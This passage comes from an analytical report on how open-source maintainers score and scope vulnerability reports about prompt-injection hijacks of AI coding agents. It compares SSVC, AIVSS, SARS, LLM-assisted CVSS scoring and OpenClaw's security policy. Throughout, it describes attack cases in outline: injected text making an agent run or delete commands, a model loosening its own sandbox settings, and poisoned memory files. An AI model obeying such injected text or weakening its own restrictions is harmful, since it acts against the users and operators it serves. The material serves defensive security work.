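In SSVC, an analyst answers a few questions in order, and the answers lead to an action rather than a single number. SSVC has separate decision trees for different groups, because a company that installs an update and a maintainer who writes it make different decisions.

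A widely used version comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). For the hijack in the cloned repository, an analyst would work through it like this:

1. **Exploitation.** The options are none, public proof of concept and active. A demonstration is public but no attacks are known, so the answer is public proof of concept.
2. **Automatable.** The attacker can plant the file in many repositories automatically but has to wait for somebody to clone one. The answer is probably no. It would be yes if agents picked up the text by themselves, for example from newly opened issues.
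3. **Technical impact.** The options are partial and total. The attacker's command runs with all the developer's rights, so total is reasonable.
4. **Mission and well-being.** This question covers how important the affected system is to the organisation's work and what harm people could suffer. A software company might choose medium.

These answers lead to Track\*, which means watching the flaw closely but fixing it on the normal schedule. If the last answer were high, the result would be Attend, which means the organisation should involve its managers and act sooner than usual. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, a last answer of medium would also lead to Attend.

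Of the questions in this tree, the one about automation comes closest to covering blast radius. Before attacks begin, however, this hijack gets the same rating whether the answer is yes or no, with medium leading to Track\* and high leading to Attend. Once attacks are active, a yes raises the medium case from Attend to Act, the most urgent category. A project that followed this tree would therefore give little extra priority to a hijack that could spread automatically until attackers were already exploiting it.

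Maintainers would more naturally use the SSVC tree for suppliers, which leads to one of four decisions: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. It replaces the question about the organisation's mission with one about public safety. It also combines whether an attack can be automated with value density to rate how useful the flaw is to an attacker. For the matching CVSS metric, FIRST gives an email client as an example of a low-value target and a central email server as a high-value one. A developer's laptop could also be a high-value target if it holds the keys to a production server or the credentials to publish a popular package, even though it otherwise looks more like the email client.

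An SSVC tree takes little effort to use, and two maintainers who reach different results can see which question they answered differently. But the categories are broad, so most of a project's flaws may end up with the same action, and the maintainers would still have to rank them. OWASP is drafting an SSVC method for agents and intends people to use it alongside AIVSS.

### How AIVSS raises the score

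AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent can make an ordinary flaw more serious. OWASP's example is a database flaw that is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email it to a competitor. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and it still appears to be the latest version.

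The analyst begins with a CVSS v4.0 score and then rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, tools, natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, interaction with other agents and self-modification. The formulas are:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

AARS (Agentic AI Risk Score) is the amount added because the software is an agent. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

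Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0, a factor sum of 7 and no mitigation. With no known exploit, AARS is 5 × 0.7 × 0.50 = 1.75, and the AIVSS score rounds to 6.8, which is medium. A public proof of concept raises AARS to 5 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 3.395 and the rounded AIVSS score to 8.4, which is high.

An analyst with no information is supposed to use 0.97. OWASP argues that for agents, a demonstration is very close to a real attack, because many attacks are plain text that anyone can copy and because AI systems can turn a description into a working exploit. This is a reasonable argument that attacking takes little effort, but it is weaker evidence that the attack will succeed, since an injection that works on one model may fail on another. It also doesn't show that anybody wants to carry out the attack.

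A factor sum of 7 is plausible for the cloned-repository hijack. A coding agent that runs shell commands without approval scores 1 for each of autonomy, tools, natural language and self-modification, which includes generating and running code. It might also score 1 each for context and unpredictability, and 0.5 each for opacity and memory. The two remaining factors are 0 if the agent works alone under one identity. With this sum and a public proof of concept, the cautious CVSS score of 7.3 becomes 9.1, and the pessimistic 9.4 becomes 9.8. Both scores are now critical, and the gap between the analysts shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.7.

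### Why AIVSS may leave the order unchanged

The same arithmetic narrows the differences between flaws. Let C be the CVSS score, M the mitigation factor and k the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. The two AIVSS formulas then combine into:

AIVSS = M × [10 − (10 − C) × (1 − k)]

A flaw with a CVSS score of C is 10 − C points below the maximum, and AIVSS adds a fraction k of that difference to the score. If every flaw in a project has the same k and the same M, a flaw with a higher CVSS score also has a higher AIVSS score, unless k = 1, in which case every flaw gets the same score. Rounding can produce ties but can't reverse the order.

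With a factor sum of 7 and a proof of concept, k is 0.679, so differences between scores shrink to about a third. The missing login check rises from 9.3 to 9.8 and still ranks above the hijack, which rises from 7.3 to 9.1. If CVSS had ranked the hijack too low, AIVSS would not have corrected the ranking.

But AIVSS would change which flaws look urgent. With these settings, AIVSS rates every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 0.5 as high or critical, and every flaw with a score of at least 6.8 as critical. OWASP tells analysts not to rank flaws by decimal points within a band. Under that rule, the hijack, the login check and nearly all the project's other serious flaws are equally urgent, so the maintainers would need another way to choose between them.

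The order can change if analysts rate the factors separately for each flaw, as OWASP's procedure specifies. In its example of a compromised library, the natural language factor is 0 because the attack runs entirely in code. But the rating guide describes the factors as properties of the agent, such as whether it keeps long-term memory, so a maintainer with little time could easily rate the ten factors once and reuse them for every report. That would restore the CVSS order.

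Separate ratings do not guarantee a large change either. If an analyst decides that none of the ten factors matters for the missing login check, its score stays at 9.3. The hijack starts at 7.3 and needs a factor sum of at least 8 to overtake it, and a sum of 8 raises its score to only 9.4. The hijack can't lead by much because the missing login check already scores close to the maximum of 10.

OWASP states that amplification can "significantly reshuffle" the ranking that CVSS produces. The formula allows this, but only one pair changes places in OWASP's ten worked examples, even though their factor sums range from 6.5 to 9.5. A deepfake used to impersonate someone scores 7.4 under CVSS and 9.3 under AIVSS, while a chain of agent failures goes from 7.1 to 9.4. Both AIVSS scores are critical, so the two flaws would count as equal under OWASP's own rule. Across the ten examples, the number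 of critical ratings rises from three to seven, and no flaw is still rated below high.

Two of the ten examples involve prompt injection. In one, an attacker gets an agent to infect internal systems, which scores 9.4 on CVSS. In the other, an attacker gradually steers an assistant towards inaccurate answers, which scores 2.1 on CVSS and 7.1 on AIVSS. These scores differ mainly because the analyst assumed different amounts of harm, so the label "prompt injection" is of very little use by itself in judging how severe a report should be.

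The mitigation factor can reorder flaws much more easily, because it multiplies the whole score. Strong mitigation caps a flaw at 6.7, so even the worst possible flaw is rated medium. OWASP calls the factor provisional and expects to adjust it using data from real deployments. OWASP also requires evidence that a defence works under realistic attacks before an analyst may call it strong, which a project with two volunteers may struggle to provide.

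For flaws whose score comes mostly from the agent's abilities, OWASP recommends limiting those abilities instead of concentrating on the code. This fits the earlier argument for containing a hijack when a full repair is slow or impossible. But the same containment step can lower an AIVSS score by very different amounts, depending on how the analyst records it. Suppose the maintainers require approval for every command. If the analyst lowers autonomy from 1 to 0, the hijack's score falls from 9.1 to 8.9. If the analyst leaves the factors unchanged and records the step as a partial mitigation, the score falls to 7.6.

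These scores are also poorly suited to comparing the value of repairs. OWASP acknowledges that equal differences between AIVSS scores do not represent equal differences in harm. The same is true of CVSS scores, which come from an expert ranking fitted to a fixed scale, yet the AIVSS formula subtracts and multiplies them. If a repair lowers a score from 9.1 to 7.6, a maintainer cannot tell from the scores what fraction of the expected loss it has removed. Neither AIVSS nor CVSS includes the number of people who use the software.

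### A score that includes blast radius

Blast radius does appear as a separate item in the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), introduced by Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*. SkillVetBench is a public leaderboard that uses a language model to review the skills that people install to extend an agent. The model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five items, and SARS combines them:

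SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) / 2.7

IFR measures how easily outside text can redirect the agent. DG is how sensitive the data is, AI is how hard the action is to undo, BR is the blast radius, and CA is how much more dangerous the skill becomes when combined with others. The score runs from 0 to 10. Hossain and colleagues chose the weights rather than fitting them to data on real harm.

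SARS is meant for skills, but it is easy to apply to the cloned-repository hijack. If every item except blast radius gets a 3, the score is 7.8 when the attack can affect only the developer's own files (blast radius 0) and 10 when it can spread to other organisations (blast radius 3). A maintainer using SARS would therefore have to think about who else could be harmed. But the scale describes the kind of spread, not the number of victims, so two harnesses with very different numbers of users could get the same rating.

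Hossain and colleagues argue that CVSS misses dangers in written instructions. Skills in their Data Exposure and Supply Chain categories had low CVSS scores (1.84 and 2.30), yet the model's verdict for both categories was Suspicious. That verdict does not come from the SARS formula, but these skills also had raised ratings on some SARS items, such as 2.00 out of 3 for how easily text could redirect the agent.

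This is weak evidence that CVSS can understate such risks. The same language model chose the CVSS metrics, the SARS ratings and the verdict, so they are not independent measurements. CVSS has a metric for loss of confidentiality, and a skill that leaks private keys should score High on it, so the low scores may partly reflect how the model applied CVSS. CVSS is also designed to rate accidental flaws, such as those in a harness, rather than skills written to cause harm.

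Detection rates also depend heavily on the reviewing model, ranging from 35% to 95% across four models in tests on labelled skills. A project that used such a tool to sort its reports could get a different queue just by changing the model.

### How reliably models apply CVSS

Maintainers with many reports may want a language model to assign the scores. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, with several kinds of prompt, on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding vulnerabilities. For each report, the vendor and the researcher had agreed on a full set of CVSS metrics, which the study used as the correct answers.

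The best combination gave the right severity level for 49.58% of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Additional training on other reports raised one small model's accuracy to 56.25%, but Feng and colleagues chose its training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is probably too high.

The models' errors were mostly overestimates. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overestimated 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because one plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, while a low score requires confidence that nothing worse is possible, which a report rarely establishes.

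In one case, a report showed that a website let users change their email address without entering a password. A model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, a claim that was not in the report, and gave a score of 6.1. When Feng and colleagues rewrote the report to separate the observed effect from the reporter's claims, the same model gave it 4.2. They identified two other common mistakes: models treated extensive damage as if it had crossed a security boundary, and they assumed the worst case when information was missing.

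Reports of agent hijacks can lead to all of these mistakes. They often demonstrate something small, such as an agent running a harmless command, and then describe everything an attacker could do with the same access. The possible harm may be real and should count in a decision about risk. But under CVSS, analysts should score a reasonable outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve, so a model that scores every outcome described will rate the hijack too high. The study did not report results for hijacks separately, so this is an inference from its general findings.

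The models' overestimates would raise the priority of hijacks only if they were larger for hijacks than for other flaws. If the models put most reports in the high and critical bands, maintainers have to choose among them some other way, such as by working on whatever looks easiest or most familiar.

The main tests used CVSS version 3 and older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Current models would probably do better, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a maintainer would see today. The email case is more worrying because a frontier model made the mistake. Feng and colleagues also cite another study in which GPT-5 got about 79% of individual metrics right on a much larger set of CVEs. Even at that rate, many scores could still be wrong, since a single wrong metric can move a report into another severity band.

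People also disagree about scores. Feng and colleagues examined four reports in detail, and the two published severity ratings differed for three of them. Four reports are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but because ratings can differ, a maintainer should keep the full vector and the reasons for each choice. A later reader can then see whether a hijack scored 7.3 because the attack was unreliable or because somebody overlooked the servers that could be reached with the developer's passwords.

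## Security policies and the reports they turn away

Maintainers score a report only after accepting that it describes a vulnerability. Many projects decide part of this in advance in a security policy, usually a file named SECURITY.md, which states where to send reports and what is out of scope. If prompt injection is out of scope, a maintainer can close a hijack report without considering its probability, harm or CVSS score, and the hijack never enters the queue.

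### How OpenClaw narrowed its exclusion

OpenClaw's list of exclusions appears to date from January 30, 2026, the same month the project relaunched. Mirror sites preserve several versions of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026). The shortest, probably also the earliest, excludes only reports about exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks". Read literally, the last exclusion covers both a hijack that breaks out of a sandbox and one that uses only the tools a user has allowed.

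The copy of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* from release 2026.2.22 still has the blanket exclusion. By February 26, however, OpenClaw's documentation had narrower wording, under which maintainers would usually close a prompt injection report if it showed no way around a policy, a login or a sandbox. OpenClaw applies the same test in a later version of the *Security Policy*.

Suppose a user has allowed an agent to run only commands that read files, and injected text gets the harness to run a command that deletes them. A report of this flaw is out of scope under the old wording but in scope under the new wording, because the harness failed to enforce a limit. If the user had allowed all commands, the injected text could still cause the deletion, but the report would be out of scope under both wordings.

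The table shows the versions in their apparent order, since most of the copies carry no date.

| Version of the policy | Entries in the out-of-scope list | Prompt injection that is out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Early short version | 3 | All |
| Release 2026.2.22 | 5 | All |
| First version with an acceptance gate | 7 | All |
| Later version | 11 | Only without a boundary bypass |
| Longest version, in circulation by June 2026 | 18 | Only without a boundary bypass |

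The list of exclusions kept growing while its entry on prompt injection shrank, and some of the additions affect reports of hijacks too. The longest version excludes reports that claim only that OpenClaw's command approvals don't account for every way an interpreter can load code. A researcher who finds a way around the allowlist, as Suwansathit and colleagues did, now has to demonstrate a forbidden command getting through, because a gap in how the harness parses commands may not be enough.

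The policy's wording is also unclear in places. After the change, the list of common false positives still contained the bracketed remark "prompt injection is out of scope" next to the narrower rule. The policy lists command approvals among the security boundaries, but elsewhere describes them as guardrails against accidents that do not separate hostile users from each other. Both statements can be true, since an approval can restrain the model without protecting one user from another. Researchers might still find it hard to predict, before they start work on a report, whether the project would accept it.

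The maintainers do accept some hijacks as vulnerabilities. In May 2026, OpenClaw (2026) published an advisory about a faulty guard on the settings that a model can change and save. Only the owner's agent could reach the affected function, which might have justified a lower severity. The maintainers kept it at high because the model "is not a trusted principal" and the guard was the boundary between the model and the operator. The security company Rapid7 lists a CVE for a flaw in a guard of this kind, which let a prompt-injected model change the sandbox policy and the login settings. Hijacks that let an agent loosen its own restrictions are among the most serious, and the narrower rule lets maintainers treat them as vulnerabilities.

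### What a report has to contain

OpenClaw asks researchers to include eight things in every report, among them steps to reproduce the problem, a demonstration of its impact and advice on how to fix it. The maintainers say they give lower priority to reports without those three because they receive so many AI-generated scanner findings.

Versions from the third row of the table onwards add a "Report Acceptance Gate". For the fastest handling, researchers have to give the exact file, function and lines at fault, the version tested, and a working demonstration against the latest code. They also have to connect the impact to one of OpenClaw's documented trust boundaries and explain why none of the exclusions applies. Maintainers may close a report that lacks any of these as "invalid" or "no-action".

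A missing login check fits these requirements well, since the researcher can point to the lines where the check should be. When an attacker hijacks an agent through tools it is allowed to use, the researcher has no faulty lines to cite and may have no complete fix to recommend. Such a report would have trouble getting accepted even if the policy didn't exclude prompt injection.

A hijack that crosses a boundary is easier to document because the researcher can often test the broken check without a model. If an allowlist accepts a forbidden command, anyone can submit that command directly and get the same result every time. A policy's requirements for reports therefore give researchers a reason to look for the harness defect that allowed the hijack, which is also the part maintainers can repair.

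OpenClaw's policy describes the project as "a labor of love" with no bounty programme and no budget for paid reports, and it invites people to send fixes instead. An obscure harness that set the same requirements for reports and also paid nothing might receive none, because it would lack the fame that drew researchers to OpenClaw.

### A second official page

On its security programme's website, OpenClaw states that "Nothing is out of scope", including third-party plugins and the skills published on its marketplace. It also offers to consider bounties for serious findings case by case. Its security policy refers researchers to the website for full instructions, but excludes reports that only show a malicious plugin using its privileges after a trusted user has installed it.

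The website may be using "scope" more loosely, to mean everything the security team thinks about. It lists indirect injection as a documented attack on all agents, and its planned defences include detecting injection attempts and requiring approval for sensitive actions. It also sets a target of 7 days for fixing a critical flaw, 30 for a high one and 90 for a medium one, but these deadlines don't apply to reports that maintainers close as out of scope. Critical flaws include remote code execution, login bypasses and mass exposure of data, while high ones have a significant impact on a single user. These definitions take at least some account of blast radius, which CVSS largely leaves out.

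The two accounts also differ on what OpenClaw does by default when a model proposes a command. According to the website, OpenClaw refuses commands that are not on the allowlist and asks the user. According to the *Security trust model* in OpenClaw's current documentation, it runs commands on the user's machine without asking, and this is "not a vulnerability by itself". The website may be out of date.

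This difference affects what counts as a vulnerability. Under the stricter default, an injected command that runs without the user's approval has bypassed a control, so the report is in scope. The looser default requires no approval, so the same command is expected behaviour, even though its consequences are the same.

The maintainers had reasons to prefer a looser default. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), they report that users complained about tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace. Peter Steinberger, who started the project, says it is hard to balance convenience against a safe default. The article also shows how far OpenClaw has moved from the typical small project. By late August 2026, it had about 388,000 GitHub stars and a foundation with its own technical staff.

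### Smaller projects around OpenClaw

Two small projects that extend OpenClaw handle the same problem with much shorter documents. ClawMaster's *Security Policy* sets deadlines of 72 hours for acknowledging a report and seven days for finishing triage, with a target of 30 days for a fix. Researchers can easily check whether the maintainers meet them. The 30-day target makes sense for a coding mistake but is awkward for a hijack that has no complete fix. The policy also gives a contact address at openclaw.dev, while OpenClaw's own address is at openclaw.ai, so a researcher may wonder who will read the message.

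Outclaw, a wrapper that adds protections to OpenClaw, stops the agent's file tools from writing outside its workspace, but shell commands still run with all the user's permissions. The project tells users about this gap, advises them to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox, and shows them the settings. This is more useful than just listing the gap as out of scope, but it helps only the users who read the advice and change their settings.

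Wrappers also make it easier to pass a report to another project. A wrapper might exclude prompt injection because it doesn't run a model itself, and send researchers to OpenClaw. If the injection used only permitted tools, OpenClaw would close the report too. Both projects would have followed their policies, but nobody would have considered whether the wrapper should ask for approval before it passes on a dangerous command.

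### How many open-source projects have a policy

Many volunteer projects have no written policy to apply. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (Kanaji, Reid and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Ayala and Garcia in which 7% of the popular GitHub repositories examined had a SECURITY.md file. That figure is older than most agent harnesses and covers software of every kind. Projects without the file can still accept private reports through GitHub or by email.

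Kanaji and colleagues studied what people discuss when they mention a SECURITY.md file. They drew a random sample of 711 closed GitHub issues, discarded 190 as irrelevant, and sorted the remaining 521 by purpose. In 414 of them (79.5%), someone asked the project to add the file or pointed out that it was missing. Another 61 asked for changes to an existing file, such as correcting an email address.

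Of the 414 requests, 250 came through the bounty platform Huntr, so much of the demand for policies seems to come from researchers who already want to report something, and comparatively little from maintainers planning ahead. The median issue about the file closed in seven days, but a closed issue doesn't mean the project added a policy. The sample also leaves out issues that maintainers never closed and repositories with fewer than 20 stars, where neglect is probably more common.

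A security policy can also confuse people. In five issues, people asked how to report a vulnerability, and some were unsure whether to follow the policy or use GitHub's private reporting button. Having a reporting channel doesn't guarantee an answer either, and one report to Cline waited 39 days.

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) studied software closer to agent harnesses. They scanned 222 open-source Python servers, each with more than 100 stars, that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Automated analysis flagged at least one weakness in 191 of them. When the researchers reported their findings to the projects, they noticed that some repositories had no SECURITY.md file. They don't say how many, so this is thin evidence of how common missing files are. Still, it concerns fairly popular projects whose software often holds credentials and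 can act on an agent's behalf.

Kumar and colleagues were looking for flaws in code, so they could send file names, line numbers and a demonstration for each vulnerability, much as OpenClaw's gate requires. Their study excludes the effect of prompt injection on the model that calls the server, so a project could fix every vulnerability they reported and still have tools that a hijacked agent would misuse.

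### What companies accept

Companies that sell AI products have more money for security than volunteers do, but their policies are not much clearer about AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 of these companies and found no public way to report a vulnerability at 96 of them (36%). Bounty programmes were run by 40%, and only 18% mentioned AI-related issues. Among model providers, 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

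These figures are not directly comparable with the 7% for SECURITY.md files, because Piao and colleagues counted any public channel, including a bare email address. They also drew their companies from commercial product lists, which would miss a harness that two volunteers maintain.

Of the company policies that mentioned prompt injection, 10 put it in scope and 4 put it out of scope. Jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, was in scope in 3 policies and out of scope in 8. Policies were most consistent when they described the result of an attack. All nine that mentioned gaining access to data put it in scope, as did all eight that mentioned defeating an authorization check. A company may therefore accept a report that describes a hijack as unauthorized access to data but reject one that describes the same hijack as tricking a model.

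The companies excluded AI issues for reasons that volunteer maintainers would recognize. Eight wanted evidence of a meaningful impact, and seven considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Five said nobody could reproduce the results consistently. Four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the problem.

A company's written policy can be a poor guide to what it does. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a policy that did not mention AI vulnerabilities, yet it fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Of the 264 companies, 115 had policies that did not mention AI vulnerabilities. This omission leaves maintainers free to judge each case, but researchers have to prepare a report before finding out whether the maintainers want it.

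### When researchers and maintainers assume different attackers

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed eight coding agents, five of them open source, and found 15 security issues. Without any action or approval by the user, they could run commands of their choice in five of the eight agents and take data from anywhere on the machine in four. They withheld the agents' names because they were still disclosing the problems to the vendors.

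Lee and colleagues trace the issues mainly to coding mistakes and permissive security policies, such as letting the file tools work outside the project folder. A maintainer can accept and fix a coding mistake without arguing about scope, but could answer a report about a permissive policy by saying the tools are meant to work that way. Under a rule like OpenClaw's, the researchers would then have to show that the agent's developers had promised a narrower limit.

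They might also disagree with the maintainers about who counts as an attacker. One of the attackers in the study can write files in the user's project folder. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is a relatively strong assumption, but they also consider an ordinary project that includes a single malicious file from a third party. OpenClaw's policy excludes reports that require write access to its settings or to workspace files such as MEMORY.md, where the agent keeps its memories, because it treats anyone who can write there as a trusted operator.

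That assumption is sensible for a personal assistant on its owner's computer but bad for a coding agent, because developers constantly open folders of files written by strangers. A small project that copied this part of OpenClaw's policy could exclude the most common route of attack.

The rule is questionable even for OpenClaw, because the agent can write to its own memory. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a scan that found a skill telling the agent to modify MEMORY.md, and notes that prompt injection could keep influencing the agent through the same file. OpenClaw treats this file as trusted even though a model it doesn't trust can edit it. If a hijacked agent saved a false memory using only permitted tools, a report about it would probably be out of scope.

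Researchers had trouble getting AI vendors to act even before agents became popular. Piao and colleagues recall that when Boucher and colleagues reported an attack on several commercial language-processing systems, they received little response, and most of the vendors did not fix their systems at the time.

### The case for excluding prompt injection

Maintainers can't make a model immune to injected instructions, and they often don't choose the model. OpenClaw's documentation tells operators to assume that somebody can manipulate the model and to limit the damage by controlling who can talk to the agent and what it can do. Maintainers learn nothing new from another demonstration of a successful injection unless it also shows that one of those controls failed.

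A boundary rule also makes reports much easier to check. Maintainers can determine in minutes whether the harness ran a command that its settings prohibit, but they might never agree on whether an agent should have believed a web page. *Auditable Agents* makes the related point that what counts as a violation depends on the policy somebody has chosen to enforce, and uses OpenClaw's explicit exclusions as an example.

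The same scan suggests how much work a clear policy can save. It produced 680 findings about OpenClaw, and the software classified 615 as likely false positives. Most of these concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. The classification assumes that the project's trust model is sound, so it doesn't show that the privileges are safe. At ten minutes per finding, checking all 615 by hand would take more than 100 hours, or about six months for maintainers with four hours a week for security.

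These are good arguments for the narrower rule, but not for the blanket exclusion in OpenClaw's early policy, which as written would also turn away a report about a broken sandbox if the attack began with injected text. A small project can add the exception for boundary bypasses and still save nearly as much time.

### A hijack that nobody owns

The narrower rule still leaves out hijacks that use only permitted tools. The harness maintainer can say that the user granted the permissions, while the user can reply that an agent without them would be useless and that nobody can inspect every page an agent reads. The company behind the model may not want the report either. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that model security issues are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

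Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors whose products rely on another company's model forward relevant reports to that company or tell researchers where to send them. This is harder for the maintainers of a harness that works with dozens of models. They would first have to find out which models are susceptible, and a model provider could fairly answer that the harness supplied the shell.

The rule also depends on the installation having a boundary to cross. OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off by default and, according to its current documentation, runs commands without approval. An injected command on such an installation can use all the user's permissions without bypassing anything. If the user has turned on the sandbox, an attack that escapes it counts as a vulnerability. The rule therefore produces the fewest valid reports about the least protected users. A project could even reduce its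 number of vulnerabilities by loosening a default, though nothing suggests that OpenClaw's maintainers intended this.

Whether a control failed has little to do with expected loss. In the earlier example, the missing login check (flaw A) would pass the test. If hijack B used only permitted tools, a maintainer would close the report. The maintainers would then never compare the one-hour containment step with the login fix, although the containment step was worth about 20 times as much per hour. They would give B too little weight even if they had judged its probability and harm correctly.

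A project can still address problems that it excludes from its vulnerability process. OpenClaw's documentation includes a restrictive configuration that limits the agent to messaging tools and denies shell commands. It also describes an audit command that warns users when strangers can reach an agent with powerful tools. These measures and the approval prompts on the project's roadmap are ways to contain the hijacks that the policy excludes. But the restrictive configuration protects only the people who adopt it, and work on the roadmap has none of the deadlines that OpenClaw sets for vulnerabilities.

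A project could instead define scope by what happens to the victim. Piao and colleagues found a policy that accepts an AI issue if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. Under that test, a hijack that deletes files through a permitted tool would count, although one that only reads them might not. But almost any successful injection could qualify, so volunteer maintainers would again have to reproduce attacks on models they don't control.

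A separate route for these reports looks more practical. Eight of the companies in the same study sent AI issues to a different form or address outside the vulnerability programme. OpenClaw does something similar with reports of certain weaknesses in how it detects risky commands, which maintainers may track as "hardening" instead of closing. It gives those reports a low priority, which would be a mistake for a hijack that could do widespread damage.

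A project with two maintainers could keep a short public list of the tools and default settings that would give a hijacked agent the most reach, with a possible containment step beside each. The maintainers already assume that injection works, so they wouldn't have to reproduce every new attack. They could close a report as a duplicate if the tool it involved was already on the list, and spend time only on reports that revealed a kind of reach they hadn't considered.

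## What surveys and workload figures say about maintainers

Maintainers need time to keep such a list or rank risks in any other way. The most detailed survey of how open-source maintainers handle vulnerabilities dates from 2024, before most agent harnesses existed. Some projects now get several times as many reports as they did then.

### What maintainers said in 2024

*A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2024) surveyed 80 maintainers whose projects appeared in GitHub's advisory database, then interviewed 22 of them. Most of the 80 were experienced programmers, but 51 had no security background and 49 worked on unfunded projects. Half of the interviewees maintained their projects alone.

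The survey asked people to list whatever practices and difficulties came to mind, and the researchers grouped the answers. The most common complaint about GitHub's security features was too little automation, which 39 people mentioned. Thirty-six had trouble with dependencies, the outside packages a project relies on, and 35 had difficulty understanding vulnerabilities or working out how to fix them. Lack of time came up 25 times, false alarms and other noise 24 times, and severity scores 21 times. People may not have mentioned every difficulty they had, so the 55 who didn't list lack of time may be short of it too.

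Ayala and colleagues provide only indirect evidence of how maintainers order their work, because they did not ask anyone to rank particular flaws. Sixteen of the 22 interviewees described trouble balancing vulnerabilities against ongoing development. One tried to deal with vulnerabilities immediately but did not have time to do so for every report. Another called security "kind of a second thought to most of us". Four interviewees judged a report partly by the reporter's reputation, and two survey respondents ignored vulnerability reports.

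Eight interviewees weren't sure how to calculate or adjust a CVSS score. One described an incentive to "lie" about severity, because a severe CVE makes a project look bad, and had noticed other maintainers giving theirs lower scores. Another admitted being tempted to fix vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs, without publishing an advisory. If these habits are common, published scores understate severity, and anyone using advisories to judge maintainers' priorities has to allow for that.

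Most of the 80 maintainers (50) received reports by email, while 20 used GitHub's private reporting feature and nine took reports through public issues. GitHub offers security policies, private reporting and published advisories, but 21 of the 80 used none of them. The most common reason for not using such features was not knowing about them. One interviewee whose project had eight CVEs became interested in private reporting only after hearing about it in the study. All these maintainers had already dealt with at least one published vulnerability, so those who have never had one probably know even less about these features.

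### How much time they have

Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* describes a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to meet its customers' security requirements. Maintainers reported spending 11% of their time on security, up from 4% in 2021. Sixty percent were unpaid, and the paid ones spent more time on security. Tidelift had a commercial interest in that last finding, though it is unsurprising.

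At 11%, a volunteer who gives a project ten hours a week spends a little over one hour on security. The earlier examples were generous in assuming that two maintainers had four hours a week for security between them, since at 11% they would need to work a combined 36 hours a week on the project.

No comparable survey of people who maintain AI tools seems to exist. The closest recent work, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), examined the code of 157 open-source agent projects and found that quality checks were common but covered agents' workflows unevenly. These findings give some indication of what the projects test, but not of how their maintainers choose between two reports.

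### From worthless reports to plausible ones

The first wave of AI-written security reports was mostly junk. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quotes Seth Larson, who triages reports for open-source projects, advising maintainers to put "near zero" effort into answering a report that looks AI-written. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, complains in the same article that better-written junk takes longer to reject.

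curl is a tool and library for transferring data, with billions of installations. It isn't an AI project, and Stenberg works on it full time, but it has published more about its workload than any small harness has. In 2025, by Stenberg's estimate, fewer than 5% of its security reports were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. The project stopped paying for reports to discourage the rest.

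curl was already receiving some real findings among the worthless ones. In the *Daniel's week* email of December 13, Stenberg (2025) counted six reports that week, including two that were clearly worthless AI output and one that was real. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to publish. In the email of April 11, Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports, one of them confirmed. The quality was high, but many of the others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, puts the confirmed share that spring at about 15% to 16%.

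By late May, curl was getting more than one vulnerability report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) described spending almost every working day on these reports and warned that the backlog would grow unless the team handled them as fast as they arrived. In an email of June 12, Stenberg (2026) reported that eighteen vulnerabilities were waiting for publication, five more than a week earlier. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that its maintainers could rest.

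In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg and the other maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and four were wrong. A report can therefore identify a real bug but overstate its danger, and the bug still needs fixing. Eleven were still waiting to be fixed when Stenberg wrote about them.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicate AI reports, according to a news story cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). By contrast, the wolfSSL encryption library project confirmed 97% of its reports counted in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026), a review of how language models are changing vulnerability research.

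The same review counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. That share makes a reporter's reputation, which four of the 2024 interviewees relied on, much less useful for sorting reports.

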